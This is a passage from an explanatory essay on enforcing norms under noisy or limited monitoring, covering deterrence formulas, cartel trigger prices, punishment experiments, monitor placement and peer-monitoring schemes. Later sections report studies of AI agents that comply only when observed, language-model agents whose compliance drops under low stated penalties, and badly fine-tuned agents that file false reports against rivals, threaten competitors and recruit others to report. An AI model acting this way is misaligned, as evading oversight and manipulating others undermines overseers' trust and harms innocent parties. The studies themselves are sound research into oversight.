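If the hit rate falls to 0.3 and the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1, a sanction of 5g still deters, but compliant agents lose four times as much on average as before. If the enforcer instead keeps the original detector and checks only a third of acts, both rates fall by the same factor. Tripling the sanction then preserves deterrence without changing the average loss to compliant agents. For a given g, that loss depends only on the ratio h/f, which also measures the strength of an alarm in Bayes' rule. More severe sanctions can therefore make up for infrequent checks, but using them to make up for inaccurate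 checks increases the harm to compliant agents. If an alarm is equally likely whether or not an agent complies, no sanction deters.

Requiring two independent alarms gives the best result in the table. The sanction is still 1.25g, because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fall by 0.09, leaving the difference between them unchanged, but compliant agents lose only a tenth as much to sanctions. The drawback is that the enforcer needs a second detector.

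The condition also assumes that agents care only about averages. A compliant agent that loses 5g in one unlucky round may go bankrupt, and a violator that cannot pay 5g has less reason to fear the sanction. In Baumann and Friehe's experiment, potential takers responded strongly to how likely they thought punishment was, but not to the size of the sanction. If that holds more widely, raising sanctions to make up for rare checks will deter people less than the formula predicts.

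### When enforcement has to pay for itself

Detection costs money, which an enforcer may hope to recover from fines. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi (2014), in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, simulated ten selfish agents travelling through a network of eight lanes. Each lane had an obligatory direction because the agents couldn't see one another and might otherwise get in each other's way. Moves failed at random 1 percent of the time, leaving the agent where it was.

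The enforcer detected each violation with a fixed probability, which the agents knew and took into account when deciding whether to comply. When it detected a violation, it turned the offender round and fined it. (The paper gives the fine as 0.1 reward units in one place and 1.0 in another.) Each sanction cost the enforcer 0.05 units, and the cost of monitoring rose exponentially with the probability of detection. Fagundes and colleagues varied that probability from 0.01 to 0.13 and ran each simulation for a million steps.

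The enforcer made a profit at detection probabilities up to about 0.09, and its profit was highest at 0.03. But Fagundes and colleagues warn that such a low probability may leave many agents travelling the wrong way. An enforcer collects fines only if agents keep violating the norm, so the most profitable level of enforcement may not be the one that best prevents violations. The model has no false alarms. If it did, an enforcer could also collect fines from compliant agents.

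Real agents may not know the probability of detection. *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities* (Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2015) presents a technique for agents that start without this knowledge and have to learn how to act.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

In some groups nobody can impose fines, and members can punish a violation only by ceasing to cooperate. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed such a case in 1984, a cartel whose firms have agreed to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output but not the others'. All see the market price, but a low price may mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak.

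The firms can sustain the agreement with a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all go back to competing, then resume the agreement after a fixed number of rounds. Each firm loses L during such a price war. The price falls below the trigger with probability h if one firm cheats and f if none does. Cheating doesn't pay if (h − f)L ≥ g, which is the deterrence condition with a price war in place of a fine. With h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a price war must cost each firm at least 1.25g, and one breaks out after a tenth of the cooperative rounds even if nobody ever cheats. L also has an upper limit, since a firm can't lose more than future cooperation is worth to it. If the firms care too little about the future, or if the price is too weak a signal of cheating, no trigger will deter it.

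When the scheme works, no firm has a reason to cheat, so they can all conclude that a low price came from weak demand. By Bayes' rule, if the chance of cheating was zero before the price fell, it is still zero afterwards. The firms have to start a price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

The sanction threshold conflicts with deterrence. If an enforcer deterred every violation, all its alarms would be false. If it then applied the threshold to each case, it would sanction nobody, and agents could start violating the norm again. An enforcer that wants to deter violations must choose a policy in advance, taking into account how agents will respond, and keep to it even when the agent it has flagged is probably innocent.

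Better signals ease the conflict. If the signal points to a particular firm, the others can fine that firm and share the money, instead of all giving up their profits. The scheme also relies on every firm seeing the same price, so that they start and stop punishing together. If each firm saw a different noisy signal, some would punish while others thought nothing had happened.

### Experiments with people

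Grechenig and colleagues tested how people punish when they can't be sure what others did. They put 192 people, mostly students in Bonn, into groups of four for ten rounds. In each round a player received 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them to a common project. Each contributed token gave every member 0.4 tokens, so a player earned the most by contributing nothing, even though the group earned the most when everyone contributed everything.

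Players then saw a signal of what every other member had contributed. The signal was correct 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time, depending on the group, and otherwise showed a random number. In most groups, players could then pay one token to take three from another member.

| | Always correct | 90% correct | 50% correct | 50% correct, no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution (out of 20) | 16.8 | 16.4 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
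| Share of opportunities on which players punished | 12.8% | 17.5% | 25.2% | – |
| Share of the possible gains that groups achieved | 56% | 46% | 10% | 44% |

Grechenig and colleagues had expected players to punish less when signals were less accurate, but players punished about twice as often at 50 percent accuracy as at 100 percent, partly because false signals made generous players look like free-riders. Each punishment was slightly milder, but not by enough to offset the higher number of punishments. After being punished, low contributors gave more and high contributors gave less. At 50 percent accuracy, groups that could punish ended up poorer than groups that could not, although any player could have chosen not to punish.

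The effect of mild noise is less clear. At 90 percent accuracy, contributions hardly fell, but groups with punishment gained no more overall than groups without it. With perfect signals, punishment became clearly worthwhile in the last five rounds, after players had learned to cooperate. Ten rounds may therefore be too few to judge the effect of mild noise.

Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, ran a much longer game and also varied the severity of punishment. They put 339 students in Sydney into groups of three for 50 rounds. Each player either contributed all 20 tokens or kept them, and everyone in the group saw the same public record of contributions. In the noisy version, the record showed 10 percent of contributions as "no contribution", but it never showed a contribution that hadn't happened. Ordinary punishment took three tokens from the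 target for each token spent, and strong punishment took six.

| | Contribution, accurate record | Net profit, accurate record | Contribution, noisy record | Net profit, noisy record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary punishment | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong punishment | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With an accurate record, more severe punishment made groups richer. With a noisy record, ordinary punishment made them poorer than no punishment, though the size of that loss is uncertain because it appeared in a regression but not in a simple comparison of group averages. Strong punishment was clearly better than ordinary punishment, but it left groups no better off than no punishment because its costs cancelled the benefits of greater cooperation.

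The deterrence condition helps to explain the difference. A player gained 10 tokens by not contributing, so with a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, deterrence takes a sanction of about 11 tokens. Players recorded as not contributing lost an average of about 7 tokens under ordinary punishment and 10 under strong punishment. Groups could have reached 11 with ordinary punishment, but punishers would have had to pay more. Ordinary punishment was therefore too weak to stop most free-riding, yet some players who had contributed still received it and became less likely to contribute in the next round.

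The two experiments support different advice. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that groups with poor information should restrict sanctions, for example through a high standard of proof. When the evidence is weak, they advise choosing between the full sanction and none rather than compromising on a light one. Ambrus and Greiner also find that a middling sanction can be the worst choice, but in their experiment a severe one can work tolerably well when only a tenth of compliant acts look like violations. They did not test severe punishment with a signal that was wrong half the time, and the deterrence condition suggests that it would be very costly.

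Changing who decides on a sanction may help more than changing the sanction itself. In a later study, *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019), groups decided by majority vote whether to punish a member. Voting led to more cooperation and higher average payoffs than individual punishment, whether records were accurate or noisy. It seems to have helped mainly by stopping individuals from punishing members who had contributed.

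### Leniency and graduated sanctions

An enforcer can also limit the damage from noise by waiting for more than one apparent violation before it sanctions. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) studied this with 384 people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, a player could pay a cost to give the partner a larger benefit, or defect and give nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main version, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and the partner saw the resulting move but not the intended one. So the noise changed the act itself, unlike in the experiments where it changed only the record.

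Players made allowances for error. When the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 66 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in a version without errors. They were also more forgiving. After punishing a partner, they returned to cooperation 32 percent of the time with errors and 19 percent without.

Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how well each strategy would do against that mixture:

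| Strategy | Payoff when benefit is 1.5 times cost | Payoff when benefit is 4 times cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |
| Cooperate until anyone defects, then always defect | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Defect once after each defection by the partner | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Defect only after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 29.67 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 28.13 |

Leniency did well when cooperation was valuable, but badly when cooperation was worth little and many partners simply defected. According to FORRT's public atlas of replications, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016, the only attempt it lists.

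Waiting for two defections in a row works much like waiting for two alarms. A partner who always intends to cooperate will defect by mistake in one round out of eight, but the chance of a mistake in both of two given consecutive rounds is only one in 64. However, a partner can exploit the rule by alternating between cooperation and defection.

The same weakness appears with fines. Suppose an enforcer with the original detector (h = 0.9, f = 0.1) looks at two rounds at a time and fines an agent only if both rounds produce an alarm. A fine of 2.5g makes violating in both rounds no better than complying in both, and compliant agents pay an average of only 0.025g per pair of rounds. Fining every alarm would cost them 0.25g. But an agent that violates in exactly one of the two rounds gains g and is fined only 9 percent of the time, so it keeps most of that gain on average. Deterring single violations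 as well would take a fine of 12.5g.

Graduated sanctions are a compromise in which an agent receives a light penalty after the first alarm and heavier ones after later alarms. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made them one of the design principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990), her study of communities that had long managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. In many of these communities, a first offence brought only a small fine. A small first fine does little harm if the alarm was false, and an offender learns from it that somebody is watching. By the time the enforcer imposes heavy sanctions, it has evidence from several occasions.

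Graduated sanctions differ from the light sanctions that Grechenig and colleagues warn against. In their experiment, the players' labels changed every round, so nobody could accumulate evidence against a persistent free-rider. Graduated sanctions need a record of each agent's behavior over time, and an agent that can return under a new name will always count as a first offender.

Designers of artificial agents have started to build in such records. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a process with five roles. A detector notices a relevant act, an evaluator chooses a sanction using the history of earlier sanctions and their results, and an executor applies it. A controller then checks whether the sanction worked, and a legislator revises the rules if it did not. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent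 AI Systems* (2026) proposes larger fines, tighter restrictions on an agent's abilities or longer exclusions when violations are repeated or the evidence is stronger. Platforms can escalate penalties for false reports in the same way.

### Do sanctions work on artificial agents?

The deterrence condition applies only to agents that count a sanction as a loss. Simple learning agents usually do, because a designer can subtract the sanction from their reward. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes an experiment on pricing programs that learned by trial and error. The researchers penalised a program whenever its price rose above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased and almost disappeared when the penalty was large.

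Language models are less predictable. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested how they respond to changes in a rule's wording and stated level of enforcement. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across models. Some models followed the rule largely regardless of enforcement, while others seemed to weigh the penalty against the benefit of breaking it. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash always complied with a firmly worded rule, but its compliance fell to 34 percent when the prompt mentioned a low penalty and returned to 100 percent when enforcement was high. In 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a similar effect at Israeli day-care centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a small fine for lateness. A small fine can look like a price, which is a risk for graduated sanctions too.

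Language models also punish differently from people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran 15-round contribution games with seven language-model agents each. In each round, every agent chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. An agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or to take three away. In the human experiment that inspired the design, people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every language model tested gave more rewards than punishments.

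Some models cooperated very well this way. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people did. Models trained to reason at length often did worse. o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and some of its written explanations described contributing nothing as the best way to maximise its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested models available in early 2025, and ran two of the reasoning models only once each, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Agents also saw every contribution exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how they would punish on uncertain evidence.

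In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish slightly lowered contributions. The agents showed almost no sign of retaliation. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next ranged from −0.13 to +0.12. Human free-riders sometimes retaliated against the cooperators who punished them, so the absence of retaliation removes one drawback of sanctions. But it may also mean that the agents were barely responding to punishment.

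Sanctions can fail to deter an agent at all. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, the agent that received almost all the sanctions wrote reasoning that treated each report against it as more of the conflict its prompt had asked for, not as a penalty. For an agent like this, increasing s makes no difference, or may even make violations more attractive. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that courts, contracts and liability rules can still reach the organisation that runs the agent. An owner who has to pay for the agent's violations has a reason to rewrite its prompt or switch it off.

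## Who should watch, when not everything can be watched?

An enforcer that can check only a third of acts has to choose which third. Checking at random is simple, but it spends as much effort on agents that have no chance to break a norm as on agents that do. An enforcer that knows something about the system can do better by choosing which agents to watch at each moment or deciding in advance where to put its sensors. It may also be able to pay the agents to watch one another.

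### Choosing which agents to watch

*Selective Norm Monitoring* (Criado and Such, 2016) considers a monitor that can watch only a fixed number of agents at a time. Before each step, the monitor lists the actions each agent could take and uses the list to decide whom to watch.

Their example is a file-sharing system with three users and a norm that forbids opening a file that another user already has open. User 2 has file 1 open. The monitor works out what each user could do next:

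- User 1 has not logged in, and can only log in. The monitor takes this for granted and doesn't need to watch.
- User 2 can upload, download or close file 1. None of these acts would break the norm.
- User 3 has logged in and can log out, open file 1 or open file 2. Opening file 1 would break the norm.

A monitor that can watch only one user should therefore watch user 3. In larger systems, the monitor ranks agents by a score:

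score = (acts that might matter ÷ all possible acts) × (acts that would certainly matter ÷ all possible acts)

An act matters if it would violate a prohibition or fulfil an obligation. The two fractions differ when the monitor is unsure whether a norm applies, for example because it has lost track of which files are open. Here it knows, so user 3 scores 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and user 2 scores 0. (Criado and Such print 0.17 for user 3, but 1/9 follows from their formula.)

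The first test compared this method with watching agents at random in randomly generated worlds with up to 100 agents. The second applied it to more than 2,900 real US regulations on when health departments may release information about patients with communicable diseases. Simulated doctors received requests for data and chose at random whether to check the law or send the data straight away. The table gives the share of violations that each monitor detected.

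| Agents watched | Random worlds: random choice | Random worlds: selective | Patient data: random choice | Patient data: selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 26% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 26% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| 60% | 40% | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 52% | 76% | 80% | 95% |

Selection helped most when the monitor could watch few agents. A slower version, which also ruled out combinations of acts that could not happen together, did slightly better in worlds with at most five agents. When the monitor could watch 20 percent of the agents, the slower version detected 22 percent of violations, compared with 18 percent for the faster version and 2 percent for random choice.

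If the monitor can't determine whether a norm applies to any of an agent's possible acts, the second fraction is zero, and so is the score. The monitor may therefore not watch the agents it has the least information about. The score also treats all agents as equally likely to break norms, though Criado and Such suggest giving more weight to agents that have broken them before.

### Choosing which sensors to buy

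Many sensors are fixed in place, so the enforcer has to choose them before it knows what agents will do. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, illustrates the choice with a smart home that has three norms: nobody may turn the thermostat up, nobody may turn it down, and nobody may open the window while the air conditioning is on.

The owner has a budget of 5, which is enough for either of two sensors but not both. A climate sensor costs 5 and records every use of the thermostat and the air conditioning. A window sensor costs 1 and records when somebody opens or closes the window.

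Checking each norm requires certain facts, and Criado values sensors by their coverage, which is the share of those facts they reveal. Each thermostat norm requires one fact: whether somebody made the forbidden adjustment. The window norm requires three: whether somebody opened the window, whether the norm had come into force, and whether it had lapsed. The last two depend on the air conditioning.

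| Sensors | Thermostat up | Thermostat down | Window | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate only | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 8/3 |
| Window only | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The owner should buy the climate sensor. Suppose somebody then switches on the air conditioning, turns up the thermostat and opens the window. The climate sensor detects the thermostat violation but not the open window. The window sensor would have detected neither violation, because it could not have shown that the air conditioning was on.

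Coverage overstates what a sensor can do. The climate sensor scores 2/3 for the window norm, although it can never detect a violation on its own. But partial credit is useful when a program picks sensors one at a time. If only fully checkable norms counted, the window sensor would be worth nothing alone and 1 alongside the climate sensor, so the program might never pick it. With partial credit, the window sensor adds 1/3 whether or not the climate sensor has already been picked.

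Finding the set of sensors that gives the most coverage within a budget is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Criado's program instead builds two sets within the budget. It builds one by repeatedly adding the sensor that contributes the most coverage, and the other by repeatedly adding the sensor that contributes the most coverage for its cost. It then keeps the set with more coverage. Criado proves that a sensor never adds more coverage to a large set than to a smaller set within it, which guarantees that the program achieves at least about 32 percent of the best possible coverage. In practice it usually does much better. The guarantee doesn't extend to the number of violations detected.

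Criado therefore tested detection separately, counting both violations and cases where the monitor could confirm that an agent had complied. In randomly generated worlds, the program detected 7 to 16 percent more of these than a monitor that bought the cheapest sensors first. In worlds small enough to try every affordable set of sensors, it detected 89 percent as many as the best set in hindsight.

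The program was also compared with a monitor that predicted agents' acts and chose new sensors at every step. In the random worlds, the two performed about equally well, but the program's fixed sensors took 71 to 94 percent less computing time. In four standard planning problems, the fixed sensors detected 17 to 114 percent more. Agents in most of these problems could do almost anything next, so predictions were poor. Switching sensors also left gaps in the record. To prove that an agent never fulfilled an obligation, a monitor has to watch for the whole period in which it applied.

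Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, give more weight to norms whose violation does more harm. For each norm, their program finds the combinations of monitors that can fully check it. It then buys a complete combination for the norm that gives the most harm detected for the extra cost, counting monitors it already has as free. In the smart home, it would buy the climate sensor to check one thermostat norm and could then check the other at no extra cost. Adding the window sensor would exceed the budget by one unit.

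Trying every combination became impractical with a fairly small number of norms, but this shortcut handled almost 300 in under a second. In almost all of the eight problems tested, it came closer to the best solution than a simpler version that ignored shared monitors. But Krzisch and colleagues measured the harm attached to the norms their monitors could check, not how many violations those monitors would catch.

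Watching more doesn't always help. In *AgentSoV*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, finding which stage of work by a team of language-model agents had caused a failure. In one system, reading the output of 10 percent of stages worked as well as reading all of them, though even full observation identified the right stage only about 39 percent of the time. A second system needed broader coverage. In a third, ignoring certain agents' output improved accuracy, because that output had obscured the signs of the fault.

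### Paying agents to watch each other

A large platform may be unable to afford enough monitoring. It could pay for more with fines, but an agent that owes a fine may abandon its account and return under a new name. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes a scheme that doesn't need fines. Agents pay tokens to use the platform and earn them by monitoring one another.

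Their example is a website with norms against abusive comments and copyrighted images:

1. An agent pays one token to submit a post.
2. Agents with fewer than k tokens volunteer to check it, and the system picks one volunteer at random.
3. If the post complies with the norms, the website publishes it and the checker earns nothing.
4. If the post breaks a norm, the website discards it and the checker earns 1/b tokens, where b is the share of submitted posts that break a norm.

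If a fifth of posts break a norm, a checker earns five tokens for each violation it finds. That averages one token per post checked, enough to publish one post. Tokens have no value in themselves, but agents need them to post, so those running low have a reason to volunteer as checkers.

The number of tokens in circulation has to stay roughly right, because nobody volunteers to check when everyone has plenty, and agents cannot afford to post when there are too few. Alechina and colleagues keep the total constant by having agents pay only each other. A randomly chosen agent receives the posting fee, and another randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the checker's reward.

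Charging a bystander for somebody else's bad post may be less unfair than it seems. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* that if violations are accidental and equally common for everyone, each agent pays the same on average as it would if violators paid. Charging bystanders also lets an agent post with a single token, since it doesn't need a reserve in case the post turns out to be bad.

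Newcomers start with no tokens. If each account came with a few, an agent could spend them, leave, and return under a new name for more.

### When enforcement can be perfect

If violations are accidental, the scheme can catch all of them. Alechina and colleagues prove that, with enough sufficiently patient agents, there is an equilibrium in which every post gets checked and no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its own behavior. But in another equilibrium nobody checks anything, so the organisers need to announce which one they want.

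Checking every post may also cost more than it is worth. Let the value of a post to its author be 1, the cost of a check α, the harm from publishing a bad post C, and the share of posts that are bad b. Checking every post is worthwhile if C > (b + α)/b. If a check costs 0.1, C must exceed 1.5 when a fifth of posts are bad, and 11 when one in a hundred is bad.

Deliberate violations are harder to eliminate. Suppose a bad post is worth κ to its author, where κ is greater than 1. Alechina and colleagues show by contradiction that perfect enforcement cannot be an equilibrium:

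1. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one, because a good post would earn more.
2. Checkers would then have nothing to find, so they would never earn a reward.
3. Since checking costs effort, they would say they had checked without doing so.
4. Agents could then submit bad posts without being caught.

The website can still make violations as rare as it likes. It first removes the advantage of violating by checking posts with probability 1 − 1/κ. If a bad post is worth 2, the website checks half of all posts. A bad post then earns 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages 1, the same as a good post.

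The website next chooses a small share of bad posts that it can tolerate, β\*, and pays checkers 1/β\* tokens for each one they find. If the actual share is β, the website checks each post with probability 1 − β\*/(βκ). With κ = 2 and a target of 1 percent, if the share rises to 2 percent, the website checks 75 percent of posts, and posters no longer gain from bad posts. If the share falls to 0.5 percent, the website stops checking until bad posts return. The scheme needs a few violations so that checkers have a reason to keep checking.

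A lower target makes rewards larger and less frequent, though it doesn't require more checks. At a target of 0.1 percent, a checker earns 1,000 tokens for each bad post it finds, but finds only one per thousand checks on average. Many agents would go a long time without earning anything.

Alechina and colleagues simulated the version with accidental violations, using an average of two tokens per agent, a volunteering threshold of five and 20 percent bad posts. With 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed very close to the theoretical prediction for a million rounds. With 100 agents, it strayed about ten times as far, which they thought might still be tolerable. The system settled after about five rounds per agent, even from an extreme starting distribution. The researchers programmed the agents to follow the volunteering rule, so these results support the theory about how tokens circulate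 but don't show that real agents would volunteer.

The scheme covers only norms that forbid a single act, and checkers must be able to prove a violation easily. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) extends it to cases where a violation is a matter of judgement. Paying for reports also gives dishonest watchers a reason to invent violations if others cannot easily verify the proof.

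### Keeping agents guessing

An enforcer can sometimes save money by hiding how much it monitors. *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) bases this idea on how agents learn. An agent that underestimates the chance of detection breaks the norm, receives more sanctions than it expected, and can correct its estimate. If it overestimates the chance, it complies, receives the reward it expected, and has no reason to change. The enforcer could therefore watch newcomers closely until they form habits, and then monitor them less.

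Meneguzzi and colleagues illustrate this with simulated drivers on a grid of 25 cells, including one no-parking cell. A driver that stops there gains 0.5 if undetected and loses 1 if detected. The researchers trained eleven drivers to expect detection probabilities from 0 to 1, then put them all in a world where the true probability was 0.5. Drivers that had expected a lower probability did worse than they expected, while those that had expected a higher one did as well as they expected and so had no evidence that they were wrong.

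The example shows how a mistaken belief can survive, but it doesn't measure how much an enforcer would save. With these payoffs, parking illegally stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection exceeds a third, so even a fully informed driver would comply at 0.5. Secrecy would save money if the enforcer convinced drivers that the probability was 0.5 and then cut it to, say, 0.2. This would work less well on drivers who shared their experiences or occasionally tested the rule.

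The token scheme can publish the probability of a check without revealing which posts it will check, because it decides whether to check each post only after the agent has submitted it. If agents knew the decision beforehand, they would submit bad posts whenever no check was coming.

When monitoring is predictable, polluters can cut pollution just for the days when it is measured. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air-quality monitors run only every sixth day. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution in the same areas every day and found that air quality was significantly worse when the monitors were off. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of failing the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate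 the cuts.

The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), which audits the US Environmental Protection Agency, likewise found that intermittent monitoring had led to underreported pollution. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), a news brief on the audit, where monitors ran every third day, soot was 9 percent higher on the days they were off. Nearly 36 percent of sites with intermittent monitoring had worse air on average when their monitors were off.

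### Agents that comply only when observed

The satellites revealed the difference because they measured pollution on days that didn't count toward the official record. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that an enforcer can never detect such a difference from only the conduct it uses to judge agents.

An enforcer bases its rewards, sanctions and test results on the conduct it observes. If an agent complies only when it thinks its conduct might have consequences, and correctly recognises when it is being observed, the enforcer can't distinguish it from an agent that always complies. Both behave identically under observation, so any score based on that conduct will be the same, and more observations of the same kind don't help. The agents differ only in their unobserved conduct, which the enforcer can't judge without observing it.

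Baum and colleagues make this argument about AI systems trained by rewarding good behavior, but it also applies to drivers and factories. The problem arises in practice when some conduct goes unobserved and agents can tell, better than by guessing, when they are not being observed.

In their view, disguised tests don't remove the problem, because even a test that looks like ordinary unobserved activity produces observed conduct. Such a test may catch an agent that fails to recognise it, but an agent that passes may have learned to comply in more situations, though not in all of them. Repeated correction can make this worse. If developers train away only the violations they detect, they select for agents in which they detect no violations, whether or not those agents comply.

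Baum and colleagues claim only that observed conduct cannot confirm that an agent complies unconditionally. Their argument doesn't show that any particular agent complies only when observed. They accept that training might favour unconditional compliance for its simplicity, since the agent never has to work out whether anybody is watching.

The best objection is to the condition that agents can tell when they are unobserved. Suppose every act leaves a reliable record, and the enforcer later picks records to check at random. When the agent acts, it cannot tell whether that act will be checked, so it cannot comply only in the checked cases. The sample then gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent complies across all its recorded acts. If the agent broke a norm in 1 percent of them, 300 random checks would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding no violations.

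Baum and colleagues partially answer this by noting that an agent may learn to tell recorded conduct from unrecorded conduct. Random checks cannot measure compliance where there are no records, and they show little about situations that haven't arisen, such as a rare opportunity where the gain from a violation exceeds any possible sanction. The objection therefore limits the argument but doesn't defeat it, because an enforcer can estimate compliance within the conduct it records but needs some further reason to believe that the agent behaves the same way elsewhere.

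Monitoring agents less because they have clean records is risky. If a monitor followed Criado and Such's suggestion and concentrated on agents with past violations, an agent that complied only when watched could keep a clean record and be watched less. Keeping some random checks on every agent would reduce that risk.

For the most serious prohibitions, Baum and colleagues prefer gates, which work whether or not the agent thinks anyone is watching. Norms that need case-by-case interpretation would still need oversight.

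## Can agents be trusted to report each other?

Agents often witness violations that an enforcer's own sensors and inspectors miss. For example, a marketing agent reads its competitors' posts, and a buyer knows whether the goods arrived. Acting on their reports takes little effort, but it gives every agent a way to get others sanctioned. Agents in a competition may use this against innocent rivals, since removing one can be as profitable as removing a guilty one.

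The token scheme for paid monitoring avoids this problem only where watchers can easily prove a violation. Ye and Steinhardt tested how language-model agents behave when they can simply accuse one another, and what a platform can do about false accusations.

### Three competitions

Their simulations covered three settings, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

- **Marketing.** Every agent writes a post to advertise a product. Each of 64 simulated users votes for at most one post, and an agent's score is its number of votes.
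- **Chatbots.** The program pairs up 16 to 64 chatbots at random and gives both members of a pair the same user request. Five simulated users vote on the answers, and the winner scores a point.
- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each agent can catch up to 100 fish per round, and the remaining fish reproduce. If fewer than 100 are left after a round's catch, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more.

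The norms came from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Agents could report one another in any round, giving a reason in words. In the simplest version, any report removed its target for the rest of the run. Agents learned who had been removed but not who had made the report.

Half of the agents in each run were bad actors, which Ye and Steinhardt created in two ways. In some runs, they gave a language model extra training on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which concerned the three settings. They trained the compliant agents on good advice and secure code, to separate the effect of the bad examples from that of extra training. In other runs, they used prompts. One told agents to win at all costs, a second also hinted that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate rivals, and a third told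 them outright to eliminate rivals with the report tool.

### False reports against competitors

The badly trained agents filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some explained why in their written reasoning. One marketing agent decided to report another because the other's product seemed to compete directly with its own. Badly trained agents wrote this kind of reasoning far more often than well-trained ones. A few also used private messages to threaten competitors or ask other agents to report somebody.

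In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' interests. A marketing agent competes with everyone for the same votes, so it gains from removing any rival, whether or not that rival follows the rules. A fishing agent mainly needs to stop others from emptying the lake. The fish stock can grow by at most 225 per round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents. If each agent took 100 fish per round, they would empty the lake in the second round. Reporting the greediest agents therefore protects the reporter's future catch.

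Part of the explanation may simply be that fishing agents could see everyone's catch, and so many of them broke the rules that even a careless accusation would often have been right. When a more expensive model read a sample of transcripts, it found violations by 70 percent of fishing agents, 62 percent of chatbots and 38 percent of marketing agents. But this can't be the whole explanation, because chatbots broke the rules almost as often and the badly trained ones still filed many false reports. Fishing agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt also filed far more false reports than badly trained fishing agents did. They accused others so indiscriminately that most agents were gone within three rounds.

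The pattern appeared again with a second language model. Doubling the amount of bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples increased false reports in the marketing setting, while changing the number of competitors made no clear difference. In the chatbot setting, agents rarely reported anyone at first, so Ye and Steinhardt reminded them to think about improving their leaderboard position and about whether their last opponent had broken a rule. These results call for some caution because pairing these thoughts may have encouraged false reports, although the compliant chatbots received the same reminder.

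### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. All of them rely on voluntary reports and punish violators by removal, but they differ in how they treat the evidence:

- **Naive** removes any agent that another agent reports.
- **Checked** sends each report to a small language model, which reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions. The platform removes the agent only if this checker finds a clear violation. A false reporter loses nothing and can try again in the next round.
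- **Backfire** works like Checked, but removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report. It treats an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate lie.
- **RepVote** gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports. A report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. When the score reaches 2/3, the checker investigates, the platform updates the reputation of everyone who contributed, and the score returns to zero.
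- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but each additional false report does more damage to the reporter's reputation.

Under RepVote, an agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected reports has the reputation

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

This treats a newcomer as if it had already filed three reports, two of them true, so its reputation starts at 2/3. That is just enough for one report to trigger a check. After two false reports, its reputation falls to 2/5. The newcomer can then trigger a check only if other agents report the same target or it reports that target again.

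EscRepVote multiplies the penalty for false reports by a factor k and increases it each time:

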